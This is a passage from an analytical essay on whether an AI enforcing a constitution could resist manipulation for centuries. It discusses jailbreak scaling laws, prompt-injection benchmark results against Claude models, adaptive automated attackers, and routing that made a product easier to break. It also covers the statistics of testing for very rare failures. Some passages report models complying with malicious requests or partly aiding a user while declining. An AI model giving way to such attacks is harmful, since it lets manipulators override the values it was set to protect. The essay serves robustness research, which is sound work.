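An average over targets can also mislead when applied to a whole institution. The power law gives the share of targets still unbroken, or the chance that one picked at random is unbroken, but an enforcing AI has to protect many targets at once. A weapons ban, for example, has to cover nuclear material, pathogens and the factories that could make either. If the founders count any breach as failure, the institution is likely to fail at its easiest target, even though the hardest ones keep the average up. The chance that every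 target survives is then the product of their separate chances, if they are independent. If two targets have θs drawn independently from the distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, each has about a 0.04% chance of surviving a billion attempts, and the chance that both do is about one in 5.6 million.

### A log-normal alternative

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the decline is a true power law. The paper treats each harmful prompt as facing a barrier of height −ln θ and finds that the heights follow a bell curve across prompts, so θ has a log-normal distribution. This distribution also includes some very hard prompts, but as θ approaches zero they become rare faster than under any power law.

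The experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On two of them, Biroli fitted both distributions to data from up to 100 varied versions of each of 400 prompts, and compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per prompt. The log-normal estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, and the Beta estimates by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

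The data also show the decline getting steeper. A power law has a constant exponent, but in the larger of the two models the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Feng and colleagues extrapolated only from 100 to 1,000 attempts, and a slowly changing exponent can look constant over so short a range.

Automated judges decided which of Biroli's attempts had succeeded, and they were not very reliable. For one model, Biroli checked a sample by hand and found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The fitted numbers therefore depend heavily on the judge. But the log-normal law predicted better than the Beta law with either judge, and also when Biroli counted only the successes that both judges flagged.

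Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose yet another law, in which the unbroken share is roughly

*C* · *N*^(−ν) · e^(−μ*N*)

The constant μ depends on the safest cases. If some come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the decline follows a power law. If θ stays above some positive minimum even in the safest case, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues observed approximate power laws in a stronger model and a much faster decline in a weaker one under attack.

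Biroli thinks the exponential stage may come from using too few prompts. An average over 400 prompts is a sum of 400 exponentials, and only the hardest prompt's exponential is left once the others have become negligible. A larger collection would probably contain harder prompts, so the exponential stage would begin later.

### The rival laws at a hundred billion attempts

These disagreements look minor at 1,000 attempts, but they matter a great deal at the number of attempts an enforcing AI might face. One of Biroli's fits covers the larger of the two models and counts an attempt as successful only when both judges agree. Its barriers have a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 2.25, so the median prompt has a θ of about one in 850. The table compares the resulting log-normal curve with two Beta curves. The first (α = 0.17, β = 19) roughly agrees with it at 10 and 100 attempts, and the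 second (α = 0.47, β = 108) does so at 100 and 10,000.

| Attempts on each target | Unbroken share, log-normal | Beta, matched at 10 and 100 | Beta, matched at 100 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 51% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 34% | 12% |
| 10¹¹ | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 45 | 1 in 16,000 |

The Beta curve in the last column stays within about six percentage points of the log-normal one all the way to 10,000 attempts. At a hundred billion, the two differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Even the two Beta curves differ by a factor of more than 300, although nobody who had seen only the results at 100 attempts could tell them apart. (Matching a curve at two points is cruder than a proper statistical fit. Biroli's own Beta fit to these data was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 between 100 and 10,000 attempts.)

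The curves diverge because each row of the table depends on a different part of the distribution. After *N* attempts, the unbroken targets are mostly those with a θ below about 1/*N*. In the log-normal fit, a θ of one in 10,000 is 1.1 standard deviations below the median, where there are plenty of prompts to observe, but a θ of one in a hundred billion is more than eight standard deviations below it. A collection of 400 prompts can't show whether the bell curve continues that far or gives way to a power law before then.

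Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a curve that fits well at small numbers of attempts may miss a term that matters at large ones. Suppose the unbroken share after *N* attempts is *N*^(−0.5) + 0.001 · *N*^(−0.1). At 100 attempts, the second term contributes less than 1% of the total, so hardly anyone would notice it. At a hundred billion attempts, it is 25 times as large as the first.

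An error in the other direction is just as easy to miss. If every target had a θ of at least one in a billion, the results at 10,000 attempts would change by only about one part in 100,000, but at a hundred billion attempts the unbroken share would be multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The chance that a target can never be broken matters even more, and is equally hard to measure. If 1% of targets were unbreakable, at least 1% would remain unbroken after a hundred billion attempts under all of these laws. Feng and colleagues suggest that some requests may be unbreakable for a given combination of attacker, model and judge, for example because a filter blocks every harmful answer. They add a term, π, to their formula to allow for this. But π applies only to that combination, and a request that never works for one attacker may be easy for another.

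*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried to fit a version of this formula to data in which many requests had failed 100 times out of 100. The fitted curve didn't match the measured result it was supposed to start from, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. Even 10,000 attempts are too few to show whether some prompts are unbreakable. In Biroli's strictest data for the larger model, 43 of the 400 prompts never succeeded in the 10,000-attempt run. The log-normal curve in the table predicts about 47 such prompts, even though it assumes that none are unbreakable. The 43 may therefore be unbreakable or just hard, and a hundred billion attempts would probably break all the hard ones.

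### Attempts that repeat or build on one another

All the laws above assume that once θ is fixed, the attempts on a target are independent. But a manipulator may send the same message many times, and against an AI with no randomness, a million identical copies amount to one attempt. The formula should then use the effective *N*, the number of different attempts. If only one in a thousand attempts is new, the 110 billion attempts over 300 years count as 110 million. The largest *p* that gives a 90% chance of survival then rises from about one in a trillion to about one in a billion per new attempt.

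If an AI chooses its words partly at random, repeating a message helps a manipulator, but less than sending a new one. Suppose half of all messages never work, and the other half work one time in five. The average chance of success is 10%, so the AI has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of withstanding ten different messages. It has a 55% chance of withstanding one message sent ten times, because half the time the manipulator will have picked a message that never works. Biroli proves that, for language models, several replies to one version of a prompt never give an attacker a better chance than the same number of replies to independently drawn versions. The gap grows as the versions differ more.

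Adaptive attackers, who change the next attempt in the light of how earlier ones failed, push the other way. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. As long as these chances are small,

*S* ≈ e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_*N*))

If *p* stays at one in ten trillion, an AI has a 99% chance of surviving 110 billion attempts. If manipulators learn from their failures and *p* doubles after every ten billion attempts, the AI's chance of survival falls to 13%. By the end, *p* is still only one in ten billion, but the chances across all the attempts add up to about 2.05. The last ten billion attempts account for half of that total.

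The published laws don't cover manipulators who learn in this way. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that depend on the history of earlier attempts, and Biroli's model does not describe attacks that refine a prompt step by step. The slow declines in these laws therefore apply to manipulators who persist without learning. Learning also makes a long run of failed attempts hard to interpret. If θ is fixed, each failure is evidence that the AI is strong and lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. But the real chance may be rising if manipulators are learning, because each failure may also have taught them something.

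## What attack success rates measured today show

Nobody can yet test a value-enforcing AI, but developers test how often attackers succeed against today's AI agents. Many of the most detailed tests concern prompt injection. The results are attack success rates, meaning either the share of test attacks that caused a breach or the share of test targets that were breached within a set number of attempts.

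### Five tests of one model

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new Claude model it develops. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in Fable, gives the results of five prompt injection tests. The card dates from September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so the figures are recent but do not describe the newest model.

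Each test gives an agent tasks, called scenarios, and plants hidden instructions where the agent will come across them. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1.

| Where the agent worked | Who attacked | Scenarios and attempts | Successes without added safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, other software tools and computer screens | People in public competitions, who were targeting other models | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not part of the test |
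| Coding | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding | A stronger version of that attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
| Computer screens | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
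| Web browser | Professional testers, who first tried their attacks on an older Claude model | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |

The added safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, another filter checked the agent's planned actions and blocked dangerous ones.

The rates for this one model range from zero to 57%. An attack success rate therefore describes an AI together with a particular attacker, kind of task and set of safeguards, and it can change a great deal when any of these changes.

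The browser test recorded no failures in 1,100 attempts, but an AI that gave way once in ten thousand attempts would have about a 90% chance of the same result. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, also had no failures across 129 browser scenarios with the full safeguards. The Decoder reported this as important, given that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

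A clean result can also mean that the attacks were too weak. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests in which agents do long business tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, anyone who had relied on the other benchmarks would have thought the model unbreakable.

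### The benchmark and the competitions behind it

The test in the table's first row is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built it with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues described. Participants try to make an agent take harmful, irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money to the wrong place.

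Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on an earlier version of the benchmark, with 28 scenarios. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

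Other companies' models did worse. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than Opus 5 had within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas the others ran in their public versions, which may have included safeguards.

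The benchmark tests models with attacks that people designed for other models. Models that were targets in the competitions usually score worse, because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic now reports the benchmark only for models that were not targets. That makes the ranking fairer, but the published rates don't measure how well a model resists attacks tailored to it, which are the kind that people who wanted to change a value-enforcing AI would use.

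Gray Swan has since enlarged the collection to the 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the table. On the larger version, 0.4% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, twice the July rate, and 4.8% of attackers succeeded when given 15 attempts. The testing conditions also changed slightly. Anyone who compared the two system cards without checking the benchmark would conclude that Opus 5 had become weaker over the summer.

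Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% is based on only five successful attacks, which Anthropic counted in 7,124 test runs. Two or three more or fewer would have changed the rate by about half. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent was operating a computer screen, 0.3% of the time when it was coding, and never when it was using other software tools. If an enforcing AI had to do all three kinds of work, a manipulator could focus on screen tasks, where the rate was four times the average.

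### The same tasks with a better attacker

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can give what Anthropic calls "a false sense of security", because a model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade combines search, trial-and-error training and ideas from human testers, and it improves based on how models respond.

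For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, so only the attacker changed. The rates below are for models that reasoned before answering and ran without probes.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% of attempts | 19.47% of attempts |
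| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

The stronger attacker succeeded about 65 times as often as the weaker one against Sonnet 5 and 34 times as often against Opus 5. Probes cut its success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

Anthropic considers this a stress test that strongly favors the attacker. Shade trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on, and it had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk detection with each attempt. Both points are fair for a company's coding agent but weaker for an institution that enforces a published constitution for 300 years, because generations of people could study how it decides, and some would be allowed to submit cases to it.

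Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 in the coding tests came from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products have a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content, and when it triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 handled the other 2,826 requests and resisted all of them. This is encouraging, but the filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 received, so the attacks it resisted may have been of a different kind from those sent to Opus 4.8.

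The same filter probably explains why the original attacker did better against Opus 5 in September than in July. Its success rate rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios it broke rose from 13 of 40 to 27. In September, 57% of the requests went to Opus 4.8. A safeguard against helping hackers had apparently made the product easier to manipulate. An enforcing institution made up of several AIs could have a similar problem if its strictest AI passed difficult cases to one that was easier to manipulate.

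Testers can also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it answered. In the July card, the attack success rate against Opus 5 when it operated a computer screen without thinking was 0.39%. In September, with the setting corrected, it was 3.57%.

### Plain requests and long conversations

Prompt injection tests measure whether an agent will mistake a stranger's instruction for its user's. An enforcing AI could be very good at telling the two apart and still let somebody persuade it to abandon its values. Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to measuring that weakness.

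Today's models sometimes fail without being manipulated. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 plainly malicious coding requests, ten times each and without extra safeguards, and it refused 90.3% of them. It also refused 96 of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, and the 16 it didn't refuse required no clever argument or hidden instruction. Part of the failure rate of today's models comes from how they judge ordinary requests, and a founder would have to remove that part before worrying about skilled manipulators.

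Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on elections using both single messages and conversations. The model responded harmlessly to all but one of 300 single messages that asked for something against the rules, such as help deceiving voters. In the conversations, simulated users pressed a little further with each message. Anthropic ran 12 situations ten times each, and the model responded appropriately in 90% of the conversations, give or take five percentage points.

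The failure rate was about 0.3% per message in one test and 10% per conversation in the other. The two tests used different requests, and a response can be inappropriate without being disastrous, so we can't attribute the whole difference to persistence. One conversation does show how persistence can work. A user kept finding new ways to ask for a list of invented political supporters. The model declined every time, but while declining it described in prose how somebody could construct such a list, which gave the user part of what they wanted.

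These simulated users followed a test plan and had minutes instead of years. None of these tests involved a manipulator searching for a flawed but convincing argument like the one in Wei Dai's story.

### Do repeated attempts behave as if they were independent?

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. Several published tests give success rates for both one attempt and *k* attempts, so one can check this prediction.

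The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be 38% and 99%.

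| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by independence | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
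| Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction every time. Rounding can't explain the July result for Opus 5, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2% within 15 attempts. Rounding could explain the result for Fable 5.1, where the prediction could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. When successes are this rare, 15 attempts are too few to show much about the shape of the curve.

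(The rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 do not form a trend. Opus 4.5's figures come from a different set of attacks, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic later dropped because its models were scoring close to the maximum. A fall from 4.7% to 0.2% therefore does not mean that the models became 23 times as robust in under a year.)

The curves flatten because some targets are much harder than others, as in the jailbreak experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues. Anthropic's tests with computer screens show this clearly. In July, Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about nine scenarios, but all the successes came in one.

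An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted attacks much less well but showed the same unevenness. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against it in a test with computer screens succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the model's chance of resisting all 200 would be about one in 10¹⁷. The measured rate equals 11 out of 14, so if this test had the usual 14 scenarios, every attempt failed in three of them. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

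The flattening helps the founders a great deal when there is a single target. Opus 4.5's chance of holding out fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. If every further tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion, about 0.2% would remain after the 110 billion attempts of the 300-year example, whereas practically no chance would remain if attempts were independent. But 0.2% is still close to certain failure, and an extrapolation from 100 attempts to 110 billion is hardly evidence. The institution also has to protect its easy targets, because attackers can concentrate on them. Somebody trying to manipulate Opus 5 in July would have done well to focus on the one scenario where it failed rather than the 13 where it held.

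### The gap to one in a trillion

An AI that faces a million manipulation attempts a day has a 90% chance of lasting 300 years only if each attempt has at most about a 10⁻¹² chance of succeeding. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%, two billion times that limit. On the enlarged benchmark, the rate was 0.4% for Opus 5, four billion times the limit, and 0.1% for Fable 5.1, a billion times the limit. Against the stronger Shade attacker, with probes switched on, Fable 5.1's rate was about 130 billion times the limit.

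At a million attempts a day, a 0.2% success rate means 2,000 breaches a day. If the attempts were independent, the first breach would have an even chance of happening within 30 seconds.

Anthropic did not build Opus 5 to enforce a constitution for centuries, and a company can tolerate failures that a permanent institution could not. Still, the comparison rules out the idea that today's models are already robust enough and founders would only have to stop them from changing. The quantities compared are not quite alike, so the real gap could be much smaller or much larger.

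### Why the gap may be smaller

The benchmark measures how often attacks cause breaches, but the founders may care only about lasting compromises. Anthropic checked Fable 5.1's failures in the browser test by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one breach in a million leads to a lasting compromise. The founders could then tolerate about a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per attempt, and Opus 5's rate of 0.2% is about 2,000 times that.

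The benchmark's attacks are also much better than the average attempt. They came from people who had entered a competition to break AI agents, and the organisers kept the ones that worked on several models. Most people who tried to manipulate an enforcing AI would be amateurs. If only one attempt in 2,000 were as strong as a benchmark attack and the rest had no chance of working, the remaining gap would disappear, and an institution could have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years with an AI no more robust than Opus 5.

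That conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The one-in-a-million chance that a breach spreads is invented, and an attacker who chose the right copy could make it far higher. The one-in-2,000 share of strong attempts may be too low. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, about one in 31 chats (3.2%) succeeded, even counting the failed experiments of people who were still learning. Those participants faced older models, but their success rate suggests that strong attempts are not especially rare among people with a reason to make them.

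Real institutions can also limit how often one person may try, investigate suspicious cases and keep the details of their systems secret. The benchmark includes none of these defenses. Anthropic's own probes reduced most of the rates considerably. Against the original Shade attacker, they cut Opus 5's rate in coding from 2.68% to 0.39%. But in the test with computer screens, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with or without the probes.

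### Why the gap may be larger

The attacks in the benchmark do not adapt to the model they target. In the coding tests, replacing one automated attacker with a better one multiplied the success rate by 34 against Opus 5 and by 65 against Sonnet 5. Gray Swan had trained the better attacker for longer, and anyone with enough computing power and access to a similar model could try to do the same.

This matters even under the favourable assumptions that closed the gap. Suppose again that one attempt in 2,000 is strong and that one breach in a million spreads, but that strong attempts succeed 18.21% of the time instead of 0.2%, matching the better attacker's rate against Opus 5 with probes. The chance of lasting 300 years then falls from 90% to about one in 20,000.

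Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. At a million attempts a day, an enforcing AI would face 200 in 17 seconds, and manipulators could share what they learned for three centuries. They would also have methods that tests from 2026 can't include because nobody had thought of them yet.

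## What testing can and cannot prove

An AI that gives way to one manipulation attempt in a billion would probably get through a test of a few thousand attempts without a failure, and so would one that gives way to one in a trillion. At a million attempts a day, the first would last a few years on average and the second a few thousand. Founders would want to know which one they had before putting it in charge.

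### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that such a run leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

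*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is at most 3/*n*, because any larger *p* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators rely on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, 3/*n* is the upper limit on its risk. A side effect that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect one patient in a thousand.

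Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%. Fable 5.1 had no failures in 1,100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.27%, but they came from only 110 scenarios, and ten attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The limit should therefore be somewhere between 0.27% and 2.7%, the limit for 110 independent trials.

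Showing that an AI meets the 300-year requirement, a *p* of about 10⁻¹² or less, takes about three trillion trials without a failure, or 8,200 years of testing at a million trials a day. Testers could go much faster with enough money. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, so a trial with a thousand tokens each way costs about five cents. Three trillion trials would cost about $144 billion, which a rich government could afford. The equivalent test for a million-year institution would take about ten quadrillion trials and cost about $500 trillion.

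The test would also reject most AIs that only just met the requirement. An AI with a *p* of exactly 10⁻¹² has a 5% chance of completing three trillion trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a *p* of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, nearly thirty times lower than the founders required.

Every trial also needs a judge. If an automated judge raised a false alarm once in a million trials, people would have three million to investigate. If it missed half of all breaches, the limit on *p* would double. Worse, if it accepted the same bad argument as the AI, it would miss every breach that argument caused, however many trials were run.

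### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three doesn't give the chance that the AI will hold out in future. To calculate that, founders have to say what they believed about *p* before the test. Suppose they had no idea, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is the Beta model with α = β = 1, which gives a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of *n* clean trials and a 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) chance of *n* + *m*. Dividing the chance of *n* + *m* clean trials by the chance of *n* gives the chance that an AI with *n* clean trials behind it will get through *m* more:

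(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million trials without a failure, a system has about a one in 100,000 chance of surviving the next hundred billion attempts. Whatever the number of clean trials, the odds of getting through the same number again are roughly even. For a 90% chance, the system must pass nine times as many trials as the attempts it will later face, so the 300-year case, with 110 billion attempts, would require about a trillion clean trials.

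Assuming that every *p* is equally likely is strange, since it implies a 50% chance that the AI gives way to most attempts. Other Beta distributions can express more sensible beliefs. Under them, the chance of surviving *m* more attempts after *n* clean trials is roughly [*n*/(*n* + *m*)]^α when *n* is large, where α is the distribution's first parameter. If α = 0.4, an AI that has passed a million trials without failing has about a 1% chance of surviving the next hundred billion attempts.

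Founders with an α of about 0.009 could claim a 90% chance. But if their β was 1, they must have thought before the first trial that the AI had a 79% chance of surviving a hundred billion attempts, so the million trials added only eleven percentage points.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite limits of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for airliner systems and a failure probability of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. They count hours instead of attempts but reach the same formula. If engineers start with no knowledge of a system's reliability and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for *t* more hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). To claim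 even odds that it will run for another billion hours without failing, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Starting a test with more confidence in the system helps only if there is a good reason for that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Under one set of prior beliefs that leads to this conclusion, the engineers would have put the chance at 46% before the test. The two researchers concluded that nobody had a way to validate such reliability in complex software. Even a team that achieved it would not know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

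Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA, using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for the chance of at least one failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten. AI developers can test many more copies because models are easy to copy. With a million copies, the wait would be about 14 months.

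Butler and Finelli also describe a favourable case, in which a system receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. If inputs arrive once a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. An enforcing AI that faced only ten campaigns a year for 300 years would need a *p* of at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per campaign, and about 86,000 trial campaigns without a failure would be enough to show it. Founders can therefore make their AI easier to test by letting fewer people argue with it. But Butler and Finelli warn that systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one, which would be true of campaigns that last for months.

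Fixing faults helps less as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long to reach in testing, and an average of 1,054 took 70 times that long. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix may introduce a new fault, so testers need a new run of clean trials after each fix. This could be a serious problem for a neural network, since retraining it to remove one weakness can change how it responds to other inputs.

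Testers also cannot solve the problem by having several separately written programs vote. They would have to show that the programs hardly ever fail together, and joint failures may be too rare to observe. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers would still most likely see no joint failure in a century of testing.

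Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the tests and the means of judging their results could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

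### What proof and simple design can add

Littlewood and Strigini examine why engineers trust some things that they cannot test for long enough. A new design may differ only slightly from one with a long record, be simple enough to understand completely, or keep its safety-critical functions in small, separate parts. The developer may also have succeeded before, although that counts for less than one might hope. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 86% after five successes, but *n* is zero for value-enforcing AIs.

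Mathematical proof is a different kind of evidence, because a sound proof shows that a specific failure never happens. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini say that the usual efforts to find bugs and prove their absence are evidence for a "probability of perfection", not for any particular small failure rate. That probability is π in the earlier model, the chance that the AI is unbreakable.

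A proof may contain mistakes, but computers can now check very long proofs step by step. Littlewood and Strigini had expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. They worried more that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. As Butler and Finelli put it, software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification.

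Parts of an enforcing AI's specification would be easy to write. Engineers could state precisely, and perhaps prove, that no export licence takes effect until five copies of the AI have approved it, or that no outside message can alter the stored weights. They could also state that a verdict must not depend on the order in which the AI receives the evidence, but proving this about a large neural network would be much harder than stating it.

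"The AI was not manipulated" is harder to put in these terms. An astronomer might ask for a nuclear device to deflect a comet. The comet could be real, or a forger could have invented it and sent the AI exactly the same data. If the AI treats identical inputs identically, it must either allow the device in both cases or refuse it in both, so if the founders wanted an exception for real comets, it will be wrong in one of them. No property of the program can distinguish the astronomer from the forger, because the difference lies outside the program. The AI could check with its own telescopes, but then the proof would have to assume that nobody had tampered with them.

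Founders could avoid this difficulty by allowing no exceptions and accepting the risk from comets. Even then, a proof that the AI never licenses anything it classes as a weapons plant would not cover a weapons plant it had mistaken for a fertiliser works. Written rules don't cover every case, and nobody knows how to specify the judgment the AI uses in the rest.

Proof therefore seems better suited to containing breaches than to preventing them. Engineers might be able to prove that a small, separate mechanism stops any single copy from changing the constitution. The British nuclear industry took a similar approach in guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

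### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

An ordinary test doesn't measure how likely a model is to fail. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure each test query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and use the riskiest queries to forecast the model's behaviour after release.

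They convert each chance *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores the share of queries scoring above ψ roughly follows

ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the point where the share is one in *n*, *n* being the number of queries they expect after release. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of the *n* queries.

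To test this, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a method that assumed a log-normal distribution were too low 72% of the time.

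However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these forecasts concerned the chance of one exact harmful answer. A smaller, more realistic experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

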